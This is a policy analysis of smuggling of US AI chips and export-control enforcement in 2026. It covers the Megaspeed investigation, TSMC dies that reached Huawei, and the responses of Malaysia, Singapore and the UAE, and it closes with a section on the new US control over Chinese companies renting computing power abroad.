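The American government has said less about Megaspeed than the press has, but the Commerce and Justice departments confirmed on 17 November 2026 that they had been investigating the company since 2024. According to the *New York Times*, the investigation began after an official visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia where Nvidia equipment was still in its boxes. Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list the next month (Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026)). American and Singaporean officials also inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang, then chief executive (ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026)).

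On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Apex and four related companies to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved" in diversion, but did not claim that a diversion had happened (Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026)). Adding a company to the list requires much weaker evidence than a conviction, so the listing doesn't confirm The Information's figures. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, and Singapore is continuing its own. No one had announced charges over the alleged shipments by early December.

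Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says Alice Huang left in August 2025. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will contest the listing, according to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*. Nvidia says it is cooperating with the investigations and complies with export controls.

If the allegations are right, the failure was in vetting a direct, well-known customer whose Chinese origins were known. Servers left in boxes were also an early warning sign, since a cloud company buys servers to run them. Nvidia decided to stop selling at least five months after the investigation began, and the Entity List designation came more than a year after that. Investigators may have had good reasons to wait, such as gathering evidence before alerting a suspect, but meanwhile suppliers without access to the investigation had no official warning.

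Megaspeed's listing may change little in practice. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, notes that the Commerce Department left out a designation it has used for Chinese AI companies, which extends US law to more foreign-made goods. He argues that the listing therefore hardly affects Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* gives the counter-argument that the worldwide rule for AI chips already covers those processors, and that the listing turns an ordinary licence review into a presumption of denial. This seems right for the most powerful chips, so the missing designation mainly matters for weaker ones.

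### Dies and memory

A buyer who cannot get finished AI chips can try to get their parts. For the logic die, the relevant check depends on the foundry knowing who its customer is. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, says Huawei got around TSMC's weak checks on end customers.

In October 2024, the public learned that the Canadian firm TechInsights had taken apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found a die made by TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. The die matched one that TSMC had produced for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo and informed the American government. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei, but the United States put it on the Entity List in January 2025.

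CSIS, citing government officials, reported that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend dies for Huawei, enough for about a million Ascend 910C processors, which use two each. The number is an estimate, and Huawei still has to package the dies with memory, and some fail. Even so, one front company ordering from one foundry may have given China as much computing power as years of smuggled servers.

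TSMC could not tell from the order that Huawei was behind it, but it had more warning signs than a server maker usually does. It had made an earlier Ascend processor for Huawei, and it is unusual for a little-known customer to order a very large AI die. BIS issued its January 2025 due-diligence rule for foundries in direct response to this failure.

High-bandwidth memory is harder to assess because Huawei and others bought much of their stock legally, before the December 2024 rules. Chinese buyers had months of warning in which to stockpile. Those purchases were not diversion or rule violations.

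SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that some HBM still reached China after the ban because companies elsewhere in Asia packaged it with a cheap logic chip. The combined package allegedly fell outside the control on HBM, and the buyer could recover the memory from it. If this is accurate, each sale may have been technically legal, and the weakness was in how the rule defined the controlled item. The account depends largely on one firm's reporting, so the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence about the dies.

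High-bandwidth memory (HBM) should be easier to police than servers, because few companies make it and only buyers with advanced processors to attach it to can use it. A large order from anyone else should stand out. But the Korean makers also sell through distributors, and it is as hard for Samsung to see a distributor's customers as it is for Nvidia to see a reseller's.

### The cases side by side

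Values are those that prosecutors, companies or reporters have given, and the stages are the latest announced by early December 2026.

| Case | Goods | Route | Value | Stage of proceedings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Nvidia AI chips | United States, then Singapore and Malaysia | Tens of millions of dollars (alleged) | Two people charged, August 2025 |
| Hao Global | H100 and H200 chips | From the United States | At least $160 million, including attempts | Guilty pleas, October 2025 |
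| Supermicro | Servers with B200, H100 and H200 chips | United States, Taiwan, then Southeast Asia | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million allegedly diverted | Three people charged, March 2026; one a fugitive at the time |
| Thailand attempt | Servers with restricted chips | United States, then Thailand (planned) | Millions of dollars | Three people charged, March 2026; Nvidia says it supplied nothing |
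| Earthmade | Servers with restricted chips, including H100s | United States, then Malaysia and Singapore | More than $300 million (alleged) | Owner charged and arrested, October 2026 |
| Gigabyte rack | One rack of 72 Blackwell chips | Taiwan, then Malaysia; found in Shanghai | Price not public; collateral for a $14 million loan | No charges announced; Gigabyte is questioning its customer |
| Megaspeed | About 240,000 chips, mostly H100s and H200s | Singapore and Malaysia (alleged) | At least $7.5 billion (The Information; unverified by Reuters) | Entity List, November 2026; criminal investigation open |
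| TSMC dies | Logic dies for Huawei's Ascend processors | Taiwan, through an order by Sophgo | More than two million dies (CSIS estimate) | Sophgo on the Entity List, January 2025; it denies dealing with Huawei |
| HBM | Memory packaged with a cheap logic chip | Through companies elsewhere in Asia (reported) | Unknown | Press and analyst reports only |

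## What do transit countries do about it, and what do they stand to gain or lose?

At least four of those nine cases involve Malaysia, and three involve Singapore. Both governments have to decide how hard to enforce another country's restrictions against an industry that has brought them a lot of investment. Malaysia has changed its own rules on AI chips and seized some servers. Singapore prosecutes buyers who lie to sellers. The United Arab Emirates has negotiated special terms with Washington that other transit countries would probably like too.

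### What Malaysian law covers

Press reports seem to conflict on whether Malaysia can stop re-exports because its law treats arriving and departing chips differently. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, but since July 2025 it has required a permit before American ones can leave the country.

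Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act 2010 requires a permit to export, transship or carry in transit anything on a list of strategic items. A catch-all clause, section 12, covers unlisted goods that an exporter knows or suspects will go to a restricted use. AI chips were not on the list in July 2025, when the trade ministry announced, citing the catch-all clause, that high-performance chips of US origin would need a permit. The ministry said it was considering whether to list them.

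Malaysian officials can therefore stop a re-export, even if the chips have not left an airport's free trade zone. Listing the chips would give officials a stronger legal basis, because the catch-all clause depends partly on what the exporter knew or suspected.

Malaysia's law still covers much less than American law, which now requires a licence at every step of the journey of the Taiwanese server described earlier. Malaysia requires a permit only for the flight to Shenzhen. It also doesn't make data centres disclose their end users, so a Chinese company can rent the server in Malaysia without the Malaysian government knowing.

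Malaysian officials may still grant a permit, and the Act does not require them to refuse the same buyers as the United States. They could, however, ask the exporter for its American re-export licence, which a smuggler would not have.

The phrase "US origin" could have been another gap, since TSMC makes most American-designed chips in Taiwan. But customs officers have seized servers that arrived from elsewhere in Asia, so they don't seem to limit the phrase to goods shipped from the United States.

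### The airport seizures

On 5 June 2026, customs officers inspected a shipment in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's main airport and found 72 servers with advanced AI chips, worth 52.9 million ringgit (about $13 million). The paperwork listed them as computer components and Malaysia as a transit stop on the way to another Asian country.

A second seizure followed on 15 October, in the same zone. The Associated Press (2026) reports that officers found 30 servers worth about 50 million ringgit ($12.2 million), declared as electric components. They had come from one Asian country and were bound for another without a permit. The airport's customs director said she believed the same syndicate was behind both shipments and three other attempts. A Malaysian company that handled the October shipment was helping investigators. Customs did not name the destination, so these seizures are not confirmed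 cases of smuggling to China.

The October servers were worth about $407,000 each, compared with about $180,000 each in June, which suggests newer chips or more of them per server. The two seizures total about $25 million, less than a tenth of what prosecutors say Greg Lui alone sent to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. Nobody outside the smuggling networks knows how much got through in 2026, so the share that customs catches can't be worked out from the seizures.

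A smuggler who describes servers as electrical parts never applies for a permit, so officers can't enforce the permit rule until they open the crates. The rule then gives them a legal reason to keep the servers. Before July 2025, officers who found AI servers behind a false label could have pursued the false declaration, but would have had a weaker case for stopping the chips.

### What Malaysian ministers said

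Malaysia's new rule came after American pressure. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. asks Malaysia to 'monitor every shipment'*, then trade minister Zafrul Aziz said in March 2025 that Washington had asked Malaysia to closely monitor Nvidia chips entering the country, and that he and the digital minister had formed a task force to do it. The Americans wanted assurance that the chips were going into Malaysian data centres.

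The government's statements in November 2026, after the reports about Megaspeed, were less settled. On 10 November the current trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence against it and no foreign government had formally requested an investigation. On 13 November his ministry said that it had not cleared either company. It described its visits to data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant as routine monitoring, and said it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips brought into Malaysia and, if so, whether lawfully. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day that there was no sign of Megaspeed moving chips out of the country.

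Johari said on 18 November that officials had not yet seen any documents showing re-exports (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). This is weak evidence that none took place, since a smuggler would not have filed the right documents. The next day his deputy announced a review of AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports. Customs and other enforcement agencies will help with the review, which will apply Malaysian law (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

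The review may be difficult. On 1 December Johari told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He had asked the United States for a list of Nvidia's customers in Malaysia so that officials could register them and watch for later shipments, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Malaysia requires a permit when the chips leave but not when they arrive, so officials can check whether a departing server has a permit but have no list of the servers that should still be in the country.

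Malaysia could collect this information itself. Johari has said that data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. Power use is a useful check because a data centre that claims thousands of AI chips but uses little electricity may not be running them. This check would not detect a company that resells some of its chips and reports only the rest.

Malaysian ministers have promised to comply with the American rule. Johari told operators on 18 November to follow it, and planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had officially communicated the requirements. After the United States blacklisted three companies it called Malaysian, the Malaysian government replied that only two were. It also said it would tell data centres not to host those firms, lease them space or provide them with services, which goes further than the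 Entity List requires.

### Singapore

Singapore has its own export controls, but its ministers said in early 2025 that the country was not obliged to enforce another state's unilateral ones. Its list of strategic goods follows the lists agreed in the international regimes. One of these regimes, the Wassenaar Arrangement, had not adopted the American thresholds for AI chips, so sending an Nvidia server from Singapore to China could break American law without breaking Singapore's. This position also protects a small state that trades with both the United States and China, because if it enforced Washington's list, Beijing could ask it to enforce one too.

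Singapore prosecutes people who lie to get servers. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud by false representation, alleging that they had misled suppliers about who would use the equipment. The offence carries up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors have to show that the buyer dishonestly made a false statement, but they don't have to prove that the chips reached China or that anyone broke American law.

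Fraud law also has limits. If a buyer tells the truth and later decides to resell, there may be no false statement to prosecute. If the seller's staff helped invent the end user, as prosecutors in New York allege in the Supermicro case, the defence can question whether the seller was deceived. Much of the evidence about what the seller believed is in the seller's records, which are often in another country.

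Singapore has run into this last problem in the Megaspeed case, where it suspects false declarations in transactions involving servers. On 12 November 2026 its authorities said they had "received limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts. CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* reports that Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, gave more detail four days later. Singapore opened its investigation in February 2025. It learned that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was also interested in the company only around June, when BIS wanted to carry out checks there. Singapore then asked for help with Megaspeed's declarations about where servers had gone. It got very little from Supermicro, which it believes was involved in the transactions, and told the Americans so.

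The American investigation had begun in 2024, so two governments were examining the same company for about four months before one learned of the other's investigation. Teo said that law enforcement agencies often have reasons not to share information. The Justice Department was running a criminal case and may have wanted to avoid alerting a suspect. But Washington was asking transit countries to do more while one of them, which was already investigating, could not get a supplier's records.

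Singapore's reputation is part of what it has at stake. Customers billed in Singapore provided 18% of Nvidia's revenue in its 2025 financial year, up from 8.5% a year earlier. Nvidia says that most of those goods went elsewhere, and the Singaporean government said in early 2025 that deliveries to Singapore came to less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. Because Singapore handles more of the invoices than the hardware, it has few shipments to inspect, but its companies' names appear in the paperwork. Teo said that Singapore wants to remain a favourable place for AI companies and does not condone people using their association with it to break other countries' laws. She noted that about 6,000 American companies operate there.

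### The Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates has the best terms of any transit country. BIS moved it into Country Group A:5, which includes America's closest export-control partners, under a rule that took effect on 10 July 2026 (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). AI chips, however, can be shipped there without a licence only if the recipient and every end user are on BIS's list of approved organisations.

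That list includes the Emirati government's agencies, but not government-owned companies unless BIS approves them separately. It also includes G42, an AI company with state backing, its cloud subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies, among them Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Others can ask BIS to add them, and officials consider their compliance record. Approval does not remove the controls on particular end uses, so the November control on renting computing power to Chinese firms appears to apply to G42 as well.

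G42 and Core42 keep their status only until 6 April 2027. By then they must "become U.S. companies" or ask BIS to renew the status. The rule does not define the phrase, and export-control specialists told EnterpriseAM (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026) that they had never seen such a condition. The phrase could mean registering a company in an American state or selling a majority stake to an American owner. G42 says it already has substantial American ties and will comply with all applicable requirements. If the United States insisted on a change of ownership, the Emirates would have to give up its leading AI company to keep access to the chips.

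Saudi Arabia has narrower access than the Emirates. In 2025 the United States approved both G42 and Humain, a company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). Even if a GB300 were only as powerful as a B200, each company's allowance would come to about 1.26 billion TPP. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would at first have capped a country in the Emirates' position at 790 million TPP in total, excluding imports by buyers with special status. Humain still holds a licence, which the United States can revoke for a particular product or user, while G42 now has a standing exemption.

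The Emirates' record on export controls partly explains the difference. BIS praises its system for controlling sensitive trade and keeps an export control officer there who works with local authorities. But in the rule, BIS also cites the country's support in the war with Iran, its defence ties and its investments in the United States, which BIS values at over $1 trillion. June Park, a political economist quoted by EnterpriseAM, thinks that defence ties and compliance explain much of the gap with Saudi Arabia, and that links to China don't clearly separate the two. An Abu Dhabi company bought 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture in a $500 million deal, and Democratic lawmakers have asked whether money played a part, but they have not shown that it did.

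A government that wants similar treatment therefore can't tell how much it would gain by improving enforcement. Malaysia can hire more customs officers, but it can't easily offer military bases or a trillion dollars of investment.

### Thailand, Indonesia, Hong Kong, Taiwan and India

Thailand and Indonesia have less developed export control laws than Malaysia or Singapore. Thailand has not fully implemented its framework for controlling strategic trade. Indonesia has no dedicated system and relies on customs and industry laws, according to Maria Monica Wihardja, a researcher at the ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*. An Indonesian company could therefore import a server and re-export it without clear legal consequences at home. Both countries would need to pass or implement laws before they could do what Malaysian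 customs did in June.

American law has treated Hong Kong as part of mainland China since the end of 2020, so sellers need the same licence for either, and smugglers gain little by falsely declaring Hong Kong as the destination. Hong Kong is still useful to them for payments, as in the Los Angeles case. Its government enforces United Nations sanctions but not other countries' unilateral measures, so American investigators can expect little help.

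Taiwan is in a different position because it makes most of the chips and has its own reasons to keep them from China, which claims the island and threatens to take it by force. Sending strategic goods to China without a permit is a crime under Taiwanese law. Taiwan has trouble controlling goods that leave legally for a third country, as Gigabyte says its rack did.

India has been in Country Group A:5 since 2018, and the November rule doesn't add it to the countries where exports need a licence. An Indian company without a Chinese parent can therefore still buy AI chips without a licence, unless the data-centre control applies. If the new licences make Southeast Asia harder to use, smugglers will have a reason to try India and other countries outside the rule. BIS can extend the requirement to those countries, but probably only after smuggling through them has started.

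### What Malaysia has at stake

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In the first half of 2026, the Malaysian government approved 95.8 billion ringgit (about $23 billion) of data-centre projects, which made up 43.9% of all the investment it approved, up from 0.4% in 2021. Companies may spend approved sums over many years, or never, so these figures are a better guide to planned investment than to income.

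People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. The estimate is hard to check because operators don't have to name their customers. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services, so if the estimate is right, some operators must be close to that limit or outside the partner programme.

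YTL Power, whose parent company is an Nvidia partner, lost an eighth of its market value, or 5.5 billion ringgit (about $1.3 billion), in the week of the Megaspeed reports in early November, as investors wondered how much of its business came from Megaspeed. Bankers told The Straits Times that about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stopped, and that they expected delays of up to six months. One said that no lender would lend to a company once the United States had opened an investigation into it. Operators expect to spend more on lawyers and customer checks, though none has published a figure.

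The effect on the whole economy looks much smaller. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that the Malaysian bank CIMB estimated on 19 November that growth in 2027 could be 0.19 percentage points lower in its worst case. That case assumes a six-month disruption to data centres and a delay to a quarter of the capacity under construction. The economy grew 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026. Malaysia's economy is worth roughly 2 trillion ringgit a year, so the loss would be about 4 billion ringgit, or $1 billion. The figure is probably so low because most of the cost of an AI data centre is imported hardware, which adds little to Malaysian output.

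The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, gave another reason not to worry. He said Western companies dominate the large cloud business in Malaysia and mostly use the capacity themselves. American companies are largely exempt from the new licence requirement, so it falls mainly on Malaysian and other Asian operators, including telecoms companies and research institutes that want to own their chips. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies in Singapore, expects delays of months for new projects with Chinese links. Nvidia's reported pause in server shipments to the region would add to these delays. Johari has told operators to continue building, because the restrictions affect only the most advanced American chips.

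Smuggling probably earns Malaysia very little. Servers that pass through a free trade zone pay no import duty, and the profit goes to the smugglers and their buyers. Stopping those shipments takes some inspection time and upsets few voters or investors. Restricting Chinese data centre tenants would cost the country much more, since they may rent half its capacity. This helps explain why Malaysia seized servers quickly but was slower to ask data centres who their customers were.

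Malaysia also has to consider China's reaction. China accounts for 17.7% of Malaysia's trade, and Southeast Asian governments have generally tried to stay neutral and take data-centre investment from both sides. "Ours is a trading nation, we welcome investments," Anwar said on 13 November, adding that the government wanted to make sure companies followed the rules. If Malaysia checks only goods leaving without a permit, it can tell Beijing that it is enforcing its own law, which would be harder to claim about a ban on Chinese tenants.

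### Carrots and sticks

Washington has mostly used threats in Southeast Asia, above all the November rule and its warning to governments that tolerate evasion. The threats are credible because the United States controls the supply of the best chips, and Huawei cannot yet make enough to replace them.

But the rule imposed the same licence requirement, in the same week, on four quite different countries. Malaysia had introduced permits and seized servers. Singapore had brought prosecutions and opened its own investigation of Megaspeed. Thailand had not finished implementing its system, and Indonesia didn't have one. BIS can argue that the risk depends on where the chips go, and Malaysia imports far more of them than Indonesia does. Still, Malaysia's efforts earned it no visible advantage, and publicity about the seizures may even have made it look riskier.

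Rewards have been smaller and vaguer. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, the Republican senator Tom Cotton credited Malaysia with beginning to crack down (Cotton, 2025). He suggested that the United States help screen foreign investors and identify the real owners of new data-centre companies, and that chips with anti-diversion features clear customs faster. Article 5.2 of Malaysia's trade agreement with the United States also deals with aligning export controls. American officials can cite it, but Malaysia's November review still depends on Malaysian law.

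The United States could now reward Malaysia with little effort by sharing buyers' names. Licence applications and exporters' reports under the new rule will soon give BIS much of the list that Johari asked for on 1 December. American law limits what officials can disclose about licence applications, but it allows exceptions in the national interest. With the names, Malaysian customs could check whether the machines were still there, as Washington has wanted since March 2025.

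Singapore is seeking a more general arrangement. Its trade and digital ministries said on 17 November that they were assessing the rule's impact and had begun talks, according to CNA's *Singapore assessing impact of new US chip export controls* (2026). CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* reports that Teo spoke that day to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and that the two governments agreed to follow up on practical arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology. Neither side had published terms by early December. One way to provide that access would be a list of approved companies, like the one for the Emirates. Malaysia would then have a strong reason to ask for the same, and the United States would have to decide whether a country earns such a list by policing its exports or by what else it can offer.

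## What happens when the chips stay abroad and Chinese firms rent them?

Remote access means using the computing power of chips in someone else's data centre without taking possession of them. It lets a Chinese company train a model on chips it cannot import. For example, a company in Hangzhou could rent 2,000 H100s in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Its engineers would upload their data and code over the internet, run the chips for some weeks, and download the finished model. Only files would cross the border, so Malaysian customs officers would have no server to seize at the airport.

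*Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, operated Nvidia chips in a Johor data centre on behalf of Alibaba. If so, Alibaba gained computing power without anyone smuggling a chip, and its statement that its Singaporean subsidiary never diverted restricted chips could also be true.

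For years BIS held that its rules did not cover such rentals. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* traces that position to advisory opinions published since 2009, more than a decade before the chip controls. The EAR govern goods, software and technology, and BIS reasoned, in guidance quoted by WilmerHale, that a company renting out computing power "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". As most companies understood the rules after 2023, a Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a licence to buy one H100 but could rent thousands without one.

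### How much computing power Chinese companies rent

EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that when BIS announced its new rule, it gave no figure for how much computing power Chinese firms rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a newsletter article from earlier in 2026, estimates the amount at about 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That is over a third of the 2.8 million it estimates for China in total, and more than the 904,000 it attributes to chips from Chinese designers.

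The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly drew a value from the author's plausible range for each group of data centres and added up the values. The largest unknown is a cluster in Johor that Oracle runs for ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent. Other ranges cover Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia, and data centres elsewhere that appear in tender documents or press reports. A multiplier then allows for undiscovered rentals.

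The estimate is only as reliable as those ranges, and the multiplier is close to a guess. The four big American cloud companies would not tell the author what share of their computing serves Chinese firms. A second ChinaTalk article also arrived at about 2.8 million, by estimating what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. That supports the total but not the split between rented, smuggled and domestic chips. Some of the rented capacity may also be open to other customers, so the figure is closer to what Chinese firms could use than to what they have reserved.

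The article also argues that delays over long distances probably prevent Chinese firms from using these chips for large training runs. A reader's objection in the comments seems right. During training, the chips exchange data constantly with one another, but they are all in the same place, so the engineers in Hangzhou only need to send instructions and collect results. The reader thought Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

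### The data-centre control

The end-use control of 19 November 2026, in section 744.24 of the EAR, requires a licence if a supplier knows that a data centre will use the supplier's chips to give Chinese companies more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Aggregate TPP is the combined TPP of all the chips in a group. "Chinese companies" here includes any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country.

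The limit of 12,000,000 total processing performance (TPP) equals 750 H100s or H200s, at about 16,000 TPP each, or 333 B200s, at about 36,000 each. That many B200s would fill about 42 eight-chip servers. At the H100's release price, 750 H100s cost about $25 million. ChinaTalk's central estimate of rented computing is nearly 1,400 times the limit.

A renter with 750 H100s can still do useful work, such as running finished models for customers or training small ones. Training a leading model would be slow. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, the chips would take about 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the amount of training compute above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities.

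The threshold limits how much computing power a data centre provides at once, not how much work the chips do over time. Renting 700 H100s for a year provides as many operations as renting 8,400 for a month, but only the second rental exceeds the limit. A Chinese company could also rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators. It would struggle to train one model across them but could use them to serve many customers.

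Operators cannot stay under the limit by dividing one cloud among several buildings, because the control adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator gives a Chinese customer 500 H100s in Johor and 500 in Jakarta through one such network, the total is 16 million TPP. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. If ten unrelated Chinese firms each rent 100 H100s at one site, none comes near the limit, but together they have 16 million TPP. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds the rule unclear on whether the operator must combine them.

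The control also covers indirect access. BIS says it applies when a customer from another country uses the computing power to train models for a Chinese company, takes part in that training, or provides models to such a company. The last condition could affect a firm with no Chinese owners that sells its model to a Chinese buyer. The control also covers American-owned data centres, because the exemption for American companies in the separate five-country licence requirement does not apply here. Oracle therefore needs a licence to serve a large Chinese customer in Johor, just as a Malaysian operator does.

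### Records, recommender systems and the February deadline

Before shipping, the supplier must obtain the data centre's know-your-customer records, including whether any customer has Chinese owners, and be able to produce them for BIS. Missing records trigger the presumption of knowledge described earlier. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), if a shipment needs no licence, the supplier must also notify the recipient in writing that the recipient will need BIS's permission if it later provides Chinese companies with computing power above the threshold.

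That later permission is needed because BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, even if the chips stay in the same rack. Whoever holds the chips must obtain it, including an operator that bought them second-hand and never dealt with the original exporter.

The control does not apply to computing power that serves only a "commercial recommender system", software that online shops and social media companies use to rank or suggest products or content. BIS considers such systems less of a threat to national security. The system must do nothing else, and anything that generates text, images or software is excluded. The supplier must report the Chinese company's name, the TPP provided and the checks it made. ByteDance could therefore rent chips to choose which videos TikTok users see, but would lose the exemption if it also used those chips to train a chatbot. The exemption is uncertain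 because, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes, the rule's preamble contradicts its text by giving operators serving recommender systems 90 days before they need a licence.

Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to obtain a licence. An application still pending on that date is not enough. BIS reviews applications case by case, so operators cannot predict the outcome. The rule does not define "significant" for this purpose, though 12 million TPP is the obvious reading.

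### Does the statute allow it?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items. The main legal dispute is whether renting out computing power counts as any of these. BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls". That is a reasonable argument for new shipments, because the rule requires a licence for the hardware, not the rental, and BIS has long restricted shipments based on how the buyer would use the items.

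The argument is weaker for existing operators. Suppose a Johor data centre bought its chips lawfully and has rented 2,000 of them to the Hangzhou company since 2025. After 19 November the chips are in the same place and used in the same way, so it is hard to say what was exported or transferred. WilmerHale observes that the rule does not identify which prohibition a licence would lift in such a case. The stated penalty is "future export restrictions", which BIS could impose anyway by refusing later licences. An operator that wants more American chips therefore has reason to apply for a licence even if it doubts the rule's legality.

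BIS weakened its case by supporting the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it explicit power over remote access, because this suggests that it thought it needed the power. FDD Action, which also supported the bill, wrote in June 2026 that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreign rivals rent American chips. A challenger could cite both, but a court would have to interpret the 2018 act itself, not the opinions of the bill's supporters. That act also exempts BIS from most of the ordinary law on judicial review of agency rules, so a challenger would probably have to show that BIS had exceeded its powers altogether.

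The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). The bill would let BIS control a foreign person's remote access to an item over a network if the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Republican Dave McCormick and Democrat Ron Wyden introduced a narrower version in the Senate in December 2025, which covers only cloud infrastructure services and "foreign persons of concern".

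Either version would settle most of the doubt about BIS's authority. The House text also seems to cover chips inside the United States. Section 744.24 does not, because a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia causes no export. But the House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and had not become law by mid-November 2026. Unless Congress passes it before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

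### Were past rentals already unlawful?

BIS reads the older restriction in section 744.23, on sales "for an entity" with a Chinese parent, broadly enough to cover some rentals. In its view, that provision already required a licence when a Chinese company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of the centre's computing power.

The old and new tests can produce opposite results. If a Chinese company rents 4,000 of a data centre's 10,000 H100s, it has 40% of the capacity but 64 million TPP, so only the new control applies. If it rents all 700 H100s in a small data centre, it has 11.2 million TPP, which is below the new threshold, but on BIS's reading of the old control the operator already needed a licence.

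Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals "significant but contestable". An operator could argue that BIS's published advice put rentals outside the rules, while BIS can point to the words "for an entity". BIS invites companies to report violations, which may reduce the penalty, but an operator that does so would be accepting BIS's interpretation. Katten recommends consulting a lawyer before reporting.

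Nvidia's 49% limit on Chinese business would not have protected every operator, because BIS's older test is based on the computing power of a single data centre. An operator with two sites could rent the smaller one entirely to a Chinese customer, meet Nvidia's limit and still fail BIS's test.

### Will host states let operators report their customers?

A licence application from a Johor data centre would show Washington who the Chinese tenants are and how much computing power they have. In late November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said his own ministry did not yet have details of operators' Chinese customers, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Malaysia's planned disclosure rules will cover only chips subject to American controls. Its data-centre bill is not due in parliament until 2027, so operators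 may have to apply to BIS before any Malaysian law sets out what they must disclose at home.

Malaysian ministers have told operators to comply, so they seem unlikely to forbid the reports. They have also asked Washington what the rule requires when a data centre provides services to third parties. The operators' contracts may be a greater obstacle. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research in Malaysia, says confidentiality agreements bind most operators, and he wants a secure channel for reporting to the authorities without exposing commercial information. Chinese customers may also refuse to cooperate. China could use the blocking power it gave itself in April 2026 to forbid them to answer questions about their owners. The operator would then have to drop the customer or risk losing its supply of chips.

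### What a check on rented use can observe

An inspector looking for smuggled chips counts the servers and compares their serial numbers with the sales records. That check would find nothing wrong if a data centre still had all its chips but rented them to a Chinese company. To find remote access, an inspector needs contracts, invoices and records of which customer rented which chips and when. These would show whether a named Chinese customer rented more than 750 H100s, and whether the invoiced capacity matched the capacity in the building.

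Who keeps those records depends on the type of data centre. A cloud company that runs its own servers knows which account is using them. A colocation operator provides only the building, power and cooling for other companies' machines, so it may know little about who uses them. It can see that a tenant's servers are drawing a lot of electricity, but must ask the tenant who is logged in.

Even good records may list the wrong party, because a front company in Singapore can rent chips for a Chinese firm as easily as it can order servers for one. A login from Singapore proves little, since the rule depends on where the customer or its parent is headquartered. The Megaspeed documents that Reuters described also don't show who the final user is.

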